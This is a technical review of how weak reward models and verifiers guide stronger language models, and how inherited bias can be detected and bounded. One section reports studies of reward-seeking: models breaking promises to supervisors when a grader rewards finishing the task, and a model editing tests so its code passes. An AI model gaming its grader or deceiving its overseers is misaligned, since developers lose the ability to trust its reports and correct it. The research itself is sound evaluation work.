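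Some of the correlation is probably built into the measure. In the setting with the lowest share, the strong model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a score below 0.25 would be more than two standard deviations below the midpoint. In the setting with the highest share, the standard deviation was about 0.30, which makes such scores far more common, whether right or wrong. A strong model that was confidently right more often would also have more varied scores.

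When the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, on one dataset the worse supervisor was the one trained the same way, and on the other it was the one trained by imitation. The weak model's training therefore seems to affect where the strong model makes confident errors. Osooli and colleagues treat the findings as exploratory because they tested only eight settings and one family of models.

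It is also unclear how many of these errors the strong models inherited. When a supervisor has low confidence, its label is close to random, and a strong model may follow its own existing bias. Training a copy of the strong model on correct labels would show how many of the confident mistakes disappear, but the study did not include this comparison.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did include such a comparison. They trained reward models on weak labels and tested them on new datasets that covered the same general quality (helpfulness or harmlessness) but had different prompts, replies and raters. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion.

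Students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels kept their advantage over their supervisors on new data. They beat them in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, by an average of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 on the dataset they had trained on. But they fell short of what a strong model could achieve, by 1.01 points on the familiar dataset and 6.37 on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the weak labels. The rest would have remained even if the students had learned from correct labels for the original dataset.

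The comparison with the model trained on correct labels shows that the poor results on new data come mostly from the change of dataset rather than from the supervisor. The tests measured only overall accuracy, so they could still have missed inherited biases, such as a preference for long replies.

PGR can mislead when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling. On one dataset, a Qwen student trained with the confidence loss beat its supervisor by only 1.72 points, but its PGR was 661.5% because the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor's accuracy.

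Le and colleagues propose a method called ANCHOR, which penalises the student for letting its internal activity drift too far from that of the original model:

loss = loss on weak labels + λ × average squared change in internal activity

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the original model's features are useful for many kinds of data, but training on one dataset can distort them. The Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset increased its lead over its supervisor from 1.71 to 3.57 points on the same data and from 1.46 to 8.19 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On average, the part of the gap on new datasets that Le and colleagues attribute to weak labels fell from 1.15 points to 0.23.

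The method didn't always work. When the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3, the method left it 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's data, whereas ordinary training left it almost level. Le and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of four replies, and the anchored models chose better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They have not yet used the reward models to train a generator, which would put much more selection pressure on any errors those models had inherited.

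## Does a stronger generator resist a weak guide?

A stronger generator gives a weak guide better answers to choose from. If 95% of the generator's answers are right, even a guide that picks at random will be right 95% of the time, and the guide's blind spots can do harm only on the few problems where the generator makes mistakes. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. For example, a guide that catches a weak generator's arithmetic errors may accept a polished proof that overlooks a case.

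### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models act as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model solved problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judged solutions by all 15 models without seeing the right answers. The pairs included weak verifiers judging strong generators, as well as the reverse.

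Verifiers were much less likely to reject wrong answers from stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B is larger than Qwen3-32B but solves fewer hard mathematics problems, so it was the weaker model here. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. The generator's strength had little effect on how often verifiers accepted right answers, and most accepted more than 70% of them.

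To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing conclusions. These surface errors became rarer as generators became stronger. In the examples they examined, strong generators missed something early and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. GPT-4.1-mini may also have overlooked more errors in the stronger models' polished answers, which would exaggerate the trend.

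Wrong answer keys could explain some of the fall in rejections. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Problems with wrong keys are especially likely to be included, because correct answers to them count as errors. A strong generator would often give the correct answer to such a problem, and a verifier would be right to accept it.

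The formula for the accuracy of accepted answers shows how better candidates and less detectable errors trade off. The figures here are illustrative:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a verifier | 20% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 69% | 75% |
| Gain from verification | 49 points | 25 points |

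The stronger generator still gives the better result, but the verifier adds about half as much to it as to the weaker generator's. A flawless verifier would accept only right answers, so the verifier's mistakes lower the result by 31 points with the weaker generator and 25 with the stronger one. By that measure, the stronger generator is less affected by the verifier's mistakes.

Writing the formula as odds shows when this would reverse:

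odds that an accepted answer is right = (a / (1 − a)) × (t / f)

Here a is the generator's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false acceptance rate). Raising a from 20% to 50% multiplies the first factor by four, so the stronger generator stays ahead unless f more than quadruples. At a false acceptance rate of 40%, the two generators would tie at 69%. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate rose by a factor of 2.6, from 32% to 83%. A generator that started at 20% accuracy would have to reach about 39% to make up for such a rise.

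In the experiments, verification by GPT-4o helped weak and medium-strength generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, its verification narrowed the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. With strong generators, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier, because neither caught many of the errors. Even the largest gains were only about 10 points. Using a weak verifier in such cases sacrifices little accuracy, but only because a stronger one would hardly help either.

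An average false acceptance rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose two verifiers each accept 30% of wrong answers. If the first has an independent 30% chance of accepting any wrong answer on each check, three checks let through only 2.7%. If the second always accepts the same 30%, three checks still let through 30%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats false acceptance as a property of each wrong answer, and notes that a verifier can be excellent on random errors but poor on those its generator tends to make.

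### Do the guide and the generator share errors?

Autoguidance works only when the weak model makes the same kinds of errors as the generator. A verifier, however, should make different errors, because one that shares the generator's misconception will accept answers based on it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this on nine benchmarks with 37 models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, calculated the same way as the 49 and 25 points in the table. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families.

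Lu and colleagues also converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content and measured how closely each generator's solutions resembled the verifier's. Across 108 generator-verifier pairs from different model families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Strong models may write alike, so the generator's strength could explain some of this correlation. Qwen2.5-72B's trouble with Qwen3-32B could likewise reflect their shared developer, Alibaba, as well as Qwen3-32B's ability.

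Self-checking may also be limited when a model already checks its work as it solves a problem, because a second check by the same model has less left to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

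Comparing models' mistakes directly requires an allowance for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses this measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and they would give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is 0.39. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

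Nine judges with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The marks correlated with the similarity between judge and model, at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation came from the models' accuracy, but 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% against 51%. The remaining correlation was generally stronger for smaller judges.

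Students also tended to gain less from weak labels when they were more similar to their supervisors. For supervisors of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 billion to 9 billion, similarity correlated with the student's improvement at −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Students that outperform weak supervisors therefore seem to benefit partly from knowledge that the supervisors have and they lack.

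A guide weaker than its generator may also reject right answers it could not have found itself. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their errors, and underrated more accurate ones. A verifier that reads a full solution can sometimes recognise a right answer it would not have found itself, which may be why Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted strong generators' right answers at a high rate.

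### Different errors are not enough

Evidence suggests that a weak guide and a strong model share fewer errors than two strong models do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged 89% accuracy, and five open models with up to 9 billion parameters averaged 66%. Errors correlated at 0.42 between two frontier judges from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small one.

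A small judge's greater independence gives it only a slight advantage over a second frontier judge at catching a frontier judge's errors, because the small judge makes many more errors of its own. If all the judges in each group were equally accurate, these figures would imply that a small judge is wrong on about 43% of the pairs that a frontier judge gets wrong, compared with about 48% for another frontier judge. The small judge would also dispute many correct choices, and when the two disagreed, it would be right less than one time in five. These are errors of judgement, and a small judge might find the errors a frontier model makes when writing easier or harder to notice.

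Nor does adding more guides help much if they share errors. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

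### Where a reward model's preferences come from

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, so it may share a generator's preferences even if the two were trained on different human choices. Christian and colleagues first traced the preference for "love" or "freedom" in existing reward models to their base models. To rule out differences in training, they then built their own reward models from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), using the same preference data and settings.

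The two versions still differed in the same way. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In other runs, about 100,000 preferences removed most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, but a similar number did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen.

Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, Llama gave relatively more weight to "freedom" and Gemma to "love", and the difference generally grew with base model size. A small guide is therefore not necessarily more biased in this respect than a large one.

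If a guide and a generator come from the same model family, their preferences can compound. Suppose a generator is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a related reward model scores "love" high enough to multiply those odds by 2.7. Under the reweighting rule, the guided generator becomes about eight times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom". A guide with an equally strong preference for "freedom" would make the two answers almost equally likely. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores but did not use them to steer a generator, so the extent of this effect in practice is unknown.

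### Does a generator learn what its guide rewards?

During training, a capable generator can adapt to its guide's errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a step verifier guided a generator's reinforcement learning. When the researchers rephrased the trained generator's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The generator had evidently learned a style that the verifier scored highly.

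A model can learn this way without knowing anything about the guide. A more capable model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, even against the wishes of users or developers. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

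Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals stating, for instance, that graders preferred one coding style and users another. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was the difference in behaviour between the copies:

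grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

In each case the user prefers the other style. Without that conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users liked that style too.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the gaps changed comparatively little between versions. This is evidence that later versions weren't just better at absorbing the documents.

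In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then given a task that required the tool. When a late version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

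Training on a flawed guide can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b for code that passed tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the trained model's average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so the model appears to have learned something more general than how to edit them. Similar training had a much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5, raising the gap from 2 points to 15.

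These results suggest a way for a capable generator to make a guide's blind spots more harmful. A model that had learned that its grader never checked citations could invent them from the start, without first finding by trial and error that false ones went unpunished. It could also be wrong about the grader and make errors that the real guide would have penalised. But the results don't show a weak model passing its errors to a strong one. Højmark and colleagues invented the graders' preferences, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks.

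## How can inherited bias be detected?

Suppose a company uses a small reward model to choose among sixteen replies that a large language model writes to each customer. The chosen replies contain many bulleted lists, and the company suspects the reward model. Counting lists can't settle the question, because the large model may write many lists anyway and some questions may call for them. A test in four steps can separate these explanations:

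1. Score pairs of replies that differ only in whether they contain a list.
2. Let the reward model, a comparison guide and a random draw choose from the same replies.
3. Vary the number of candidates and see whether the share of lists changes with it.
4. Have people, an exact check or a judge with different errors assess the chosen replies.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs test the guide alone. The guide scores two versions of a reply that have the same content, one with a list and one without. If it consistently scores the version with a list higher, the reason can't be that lists tend to come with better advice.

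It is hard to make pairs of replies that differ in only one feature. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite each reply, and it often changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should hardly affect its score. The reward model gave one review with typos a score of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model takes off two points for an opening vowel.

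Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. For a reply that starts with the feature, the estimate is

effect of the feature = score with it removed and then restored − score with it removed

Here the effect is zero, as it should be. The method assumes that the rewriter makes similar side changes in both directions, and that these add to the score independently of the feature. On several public reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short replies did. Reber and colleagues suggest that some reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

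The pairs should come from prompts like those the system will receive. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, strongly preferred lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The company could first test for the biases that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another*: those concerning length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the styles of particular models and the order of answers.

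A preference in matched pairs doesn't prove that a bias reaches the output, because other differences between real replies can outweigh it.

### Choices from one pool

The company therefore has the large model write sixteen replies to each prompt, and every selector chooses from the same sixteen. Amrhein and Sennrich compared translation metrics this way, and Liu and colleagues did the same with an original and an edited reward model. Because the candidates are identical, differences between selectors can't come from generator settings or a lucky batch of replies. The random draw shows how often lists appear without a guide.

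Suppose lists appear in 30% of the replies chosen at random, 42% of those chosen by the company's guide and 31% of those chosen by the comparison guide. The company's guide has raised the share by 12 percentage points over random choice. Part of that rise may not be bias, since even a flawless guide would choose more replies with lists if those replies were better.

The comparison guide helps to estimate how much of the 12 points is deserved. If it is neutral about lists and judges quality as well as the company's guide does, better replies account for 1 point and inherited bias for the other 11. The figure of 11 is an overestimate if the comparison guide penalises lists, and an underestimate if it also favours them, but less strongly. If it is a poor judge, its choices will be nearly random and contain about 30% lists, however good the replies with lists are.

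The company can use matched pairs to test whether the comparison guide is neutral about lists, and can assess that guide's choices to see whether it recognises good replies. Without those checks, the company can conclude only that its own guide increased the number of lists and chose them more often than the comparison guide did. A corrected copy of the company's own guide would be a better comparison, because the two would differ in fewer ways.

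### How many outputs are needed?

Small tests often miss real effects. If each selector works on a separate set of prompts, the number of outputs needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For a rise from 30% to 36%,

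n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2304) / 0.0036 ≈ 960

Detecting the rise from 30% to 42% would take only about 250 outputs per selector, but detecting the comparison guide's rise from 30% to 31% would take about 33,000. In a test of ordinary size, the comparison guide's choices would therefore look the same as random ones.

Choosing from shared pools reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose only the guide's choice has a list in 13% of pools, only the random choice has one in 7%, and the two choices match in the rest. The shares still differ by 6 points, but about 430 prompts are enough to detect the difference. The company can also replace the random choice with the share of lists in the whole pool, which is the average that many random draws would approach. This removes the random variation of a single draw and cuts the number of prompts needed to roughly 500, even if lists are equally common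 in every pool.

### Selection pressure

If the guide's ranking causes the extra lists, they should disappear when the guide has only one candidate to choose from. A share of 42% with a single candidate would point to a fault in the test, such as a different prompt in the guided runs.

The company doesn't need new replies to test smaller pools. Once the guide has ranked all sixteen, simple counting shows how often each would win in a random subset of k replies. For the reply in position r from the bottom, the probability is

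C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(16, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of four, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top reply wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. If only the top two replies have lists, the expected share of lists is 50% with one candidate, 83% with two and 100% with three or four.

A rising curve shows that the guide's scores favour replies with lists, but it doesn't show why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that reward models with no preference for a feature in matched pairs still selected it more often as the number of candidates grew, because the generator's better replies tended to contain it. A curve that levels off or falls doesn't rule out a bias in the guide, since strong selection pressure can reverse the bias's effect.

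If the guide has a blind spot, the curve may stay flat. If a better guide choosing from the same pools lowers the share of errors, that is evidence of a problem.

### Who should judge the result?

Counting lists doesn't show whether the replies became worse, so the company also needs an assessment that doesn't depend on the guide. The assessors shouldn't know which selector chose each reply. Exact checks work for sums and for code with thorough tests. People or another model must judge most other qualities, and a model that shares the guide's blind spot will miss the damage.

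*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example of a blind spot shared by related models. The researchers trained a model to write bad replies that would fool a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. People judged 83% of these replies to be worse than the ordinary replies the reward model had scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 agreed in 71% of cases, but Llama 405B agreed in only 24%. Both judge models had to give the same verdict with the replies in either order, so that requirement can't explain the gap. A weakness common to Llama models might explain it, although Llama 405B recognised most of the bad replies written to fool two other reward models.

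Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and generator against known answers. The company could have people label a few hundred replies from each selector, then check whether the judge misses more errors in its own guide's choices than in the random ones.

Adding judges doesn't increase the number of outputs in the test. If ten judges each assess the same 960 replies, the sample is still 960 replies, not 9,600. Hossain and colleagues warn that treating every judge's vote as an independent observation makes results look more certain than they are.

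### When no pool exists

A guide that supplies gradients or shifts word probabilities acts during generation, so there are no finished candidates to share. With images, researchers can instead fix the prompt and starting noise, then compare the image generated without guidance to versions generated at several guidance weights. Running the same test with a comparison guide, or with an objective that wasn't learned from data, helps separate the guide's preferences from the effects of optimisation itself.

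The guides also need comparable influence. The scale of the scores doesn't matter in best-of-n, but in gradient guidance, a guide whose scores vary ten times as much pushes ten times as hard at the same guidance weight. Researchers can rescale the scores to the same spread, or compare runs in which the guides changed the images by similar amounts.

Matched pairs still work, and sets of images can vary two features at once. Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted each reward model's scores to an equation of this form:

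score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

The last term shows whether the effect of race differs between men and women. For instance, it could reveal a larger penalty for Black women than the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

When the guide is used in training, the closest substitute for a shared pool is identical copies of the generator. Researchers train one copy with the suspect guide and another with a corrected guide, keeping the prompts and settings the same. If the student is trained on weak labels, the comparison copy learns from correct labels. Selection pressure increases during training, so researchers can save each copy at several stages and compare copies that have moved equally far from the original generator.

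Sampling 960 outputs from one trained model measures that model well, but a second run with the same guide might give a different share by chance. The test therefore needs several runs per guide, which can take a lot of compute. Best-of-n with the same guide takes less compute and can serve as a first check, though training can eventually produce outputs that were not in any initial pool.

### Finding biases that nobody has named

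Matched pairs test only features that someone has thought of, but when outputs are very short, researchers can test every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 each, as a reply to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One model with 2 billion parameters gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "blacks" a score of −9.25, close to the −9.31 it gave "killers". Rankings differed widely even between models with similar training, so auditing one guide doesn't replace auditing another.

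Longer outputs require a directed search for bad replies with high scores. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to produce replies on which two reward models disagreed. Its training reward was

r₁ − λ × r₂

where r₁ is the score from the reward model under test, r₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is usually above one. The formula applied only when r₁ was above the average for ordinary replies, so the search had to fool the model under test as well as displease the other.

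The reward models had 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, far more than the model that searched for their weaknesses. People agreed that the resulting replies were worse than ordinary ones in 79–100% of cases. Training a model for longer to maximise the score succeeded only 18–24% of the time. The search also found a different flaw in each reward model. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation.

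The reverse mistake, giving a good reply a low score, matters just as much when a verifier rejects unusual correct answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for both kinds of mistake. To find underrated replies, they started with a model that had learned to write good ones. At each word, they picked one of the model's most probable choices that kept the reward model's score low and the text coherent. To find overrated replies, they started with a model trained on reversed preferences and pushed the score up instead.

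Both the reward models and the writing models had 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked whether each reply was still good or bad as intended. The method was better than random edits or prompts about chosen features at finding good replies that the reward models underrated, but not clearly better at finding bad replies that they overrated. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that it finds examples of failure but not their causes, and that it may never find every failure.

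### From examples to causes

Wang and colleagues automated the next stage. A language model reads replies and their scores, then proposes features that might raise the reward model's score. The system tests these features on matched pairs of replies and keeps those that raise the score but make the reply worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then asks for variations on the features it kept.

Testing a hundred harmless features at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms by chance. The researchers therefore multiplied each p-value by the number of features tested, used fresh prompts and had three different models rewrite the replies. Of the 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B that passed this stage, 10 held up on a final set of prompts.

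One search began with a reply that contained a typo. The system proposed spelling errors and then repeated words, but both lowered the score. It then tried extra spaces between words, which raised it. Answers about politics scored 0.41 points higher with triple spaces than with normal spacing, a preference few people would have thought to test. The researchers also followed up a more serious possible bias by adding invented details to answers about events that never happened. This raised the score by 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the invented version only about 16% of the time.

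Plausible explanations of a guide's choices often fail such tests. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required each proposed feature to raise a low-scoring reply's score when added and to lower a high-scoring reply's score when removed. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, and smaller models trained on the test results reached 38–48%. A developer who reads some high-scoring replies and guesses what they have in common could easily be wrong too.

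A confirmed flaw in the guide still needs testing on the company's real generator, because a model trained to fool the guide may write gibberish that the generator never would.

### When two guides disagree, and when they agree

It takes less work to look for unknown errors by having two guides judge the same outputs and reading the cases where they disagree. If the question has a right answer, at least one guide must be wrong in each of these cases. This method uncovers fewer errors when the guides share more of them.

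Suppose two verifiers each judge whether 1,000 answers are right or wrong, and each makes 100 mistakes. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 180 answers, and checking those reveals 90 of the first verifier's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 90 answers, and checking those reveals 45 of its mistakes. Both verifiers make the other 55 mistakes, so checking their disagreements doesn't reveal them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their search, which can miss bad replies that both reward models rate highly.

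Agreement among many guides can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all the judges were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51, so as many as 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts may have been wrong. Half of the mistakes on those 51 items were incorrect uses of the label "contradiction". Hossain and colleagues estimate that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

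Even a different kind of judge may miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when told to watch for wording that the decision model might take too literally. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed or may have followed unwritten conventions.

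The company should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which its guides agree. In the example with correlated errors, the guides are wrong in about 6% of those cases, so a sample of 100 would contain about six mistakes that the company would miss if it read only the disagreements.

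## How far can inherited bias be bounded and reduced?

A company that suspects a bias in its guide can use a few simple methods to calculate upper limits on the harm the bias could do. These limits depend on how the guide affects the output and on what the company has measured.

### The best-of-n ceiling

Under best-of-n, the output can have a feature only if at least one candidate has it. If the generator produces the feature with probability p, one candidate lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent candidates all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The feature's share of the output is therefore at most

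1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A guide reaches this ceiling if it always ranks candidates with the feature first. For a feature that appears in 1% of the generator's outputs, the ceiling is 15% with 16 candidates and 92% with 256. A feature that the generator never produces stays at zero, however the guide scores the candidates. Choosing among n candidates can make a feature at most n times as common.

The ceiling holds for any guide, provided p is measured on the same kinds of prompts and with the same generator settings. p can be averaged over many prompts, because a ceiling calculated from the average is never too low, though it can be much too high. For example, if the feature appears in every reply to 1% of prompts and in no other replies, its share stays at 1% whichever replies the guide selects, but the formula gives a ceiling of 15%.

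### The odds bound

For methods that follow the reweighting rule, such as reinforcement learning, the limit depends on the size of the bias. Let q(y) be the score that the guide would give output y without its bias, and b(y) the amount that the bias adds. The rule then gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βq(y)) × e^(βb(y))

The first two factors describe the generator under the unbiased guide, so the bias contributes only the last one. Suppose b(y) varies by at most B between any two outputs. Outputs with the feature can then gain at most a factor of e^(βB) over outputs without it, and rescaling the probabilities doesn't affect this ratio. Therefore

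odds with the bias ≤ e^(βB) × odds without the bias

The odds can't fall by more than the same factor either. A uniform bonus for the feature reaches the limit, while a less uniform bias usually stays below it.

Suppose 20% of replies would contain a list under the unbiased guide, with B = 0.5 and β = 2. The odds of a list can then rise from 0.25 to at most 0.68, or a share of about 40%. To keep the share below 25%, the company would have to lower β to about 0.58.

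B is hard to find because it depends on the most extreme values of the bias over all possible replies, and matched pairs show only how much a list adds to the score of an ordinary reply. A guide that adds 0.5 for a list in ordinary text might add 5 for a list of gibberish, and training can lead the stronger model to produce such replies. The bound also doesn't apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a bonus of 0.001 could decide every choice between candidates that would otherwise tie.

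### The divergence bound

Another limit on best-of-n uses the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. It is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Several earlier papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula comes from ranking all the generator's outputs by score, from position u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. A random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls below position u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/n over those outputs, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

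Real outputs are discrete, so each one covers a range of positions. Treating a range as a single output cannot raise the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. The proof assumes a finite number of possible outputs and no tied scores. The bound can be far above the true divergence. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

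Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a divergence into a limit on how far any feature's share can move:

change in share ≤ √(KL / 2)

With four candidates, the divergence is at most 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so no feature's share can change by more than 56 percentage points. The direct ceiling gives a tighter limit of 47 points, reached when a feature's share rises from 37% to 84%.

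| Candidates | Highest share for a feature that starts at 1% | Largest change in any feature's share, from the ceiling | Largest change, from the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 25 points | 31 points |
| 4 | 4% | 47 points | 56 points |
| 16 | 15% | 78 points | 96 points |
| 256 | 92% | 97 points | No limit |

The divergence is more useful for training, where the ceiling can't be calculated because there is no n. If researchers estimate a divergence of 0.02 nats between the trained generator's replies and the original's, Pinsker's inequality implies that no feature's share has changed by more than 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the inequality gives no useful limit.

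### The audit bound

The company can also inspect a random sample of outputs. If 1% of outputs had a certain defect, a sample of 300 would contain no defective outputs only 4.9% of the time. Finding no defects in 300 outputs therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Finding one raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the inspector catches every defect. If the inspector misses half of them, a clean sample only shows that the rate is below about 2%. The outputs must also come from independently chosen prompts, since 300 replies to the same ten prompts give much weaker evidence about other prompts.

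Selection can make a rare defect much more common, so it matters whether the inspector checks replies from before or after selection. If 300 replies from the unguided generator are clean, the defect could still appear in 1% of its replies, and best-of-16 could raise that to 15%. To show from unguided replies alone that the rate after selection is below 1%, the company would need about 4,800 clean ones. It takes much less work to inspect the guided replies, and to repeat the inspection whenever the guide, the generator or the number of candidates changes.

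### What the bounds don't cover

An audit for wrong dates can't be used to bound the rate of invented quotations. The largest changes in the table apply to every feature, including ones nobody has thought of, but they are too large to be reassuring and don't give an unknown defect's starting rate.

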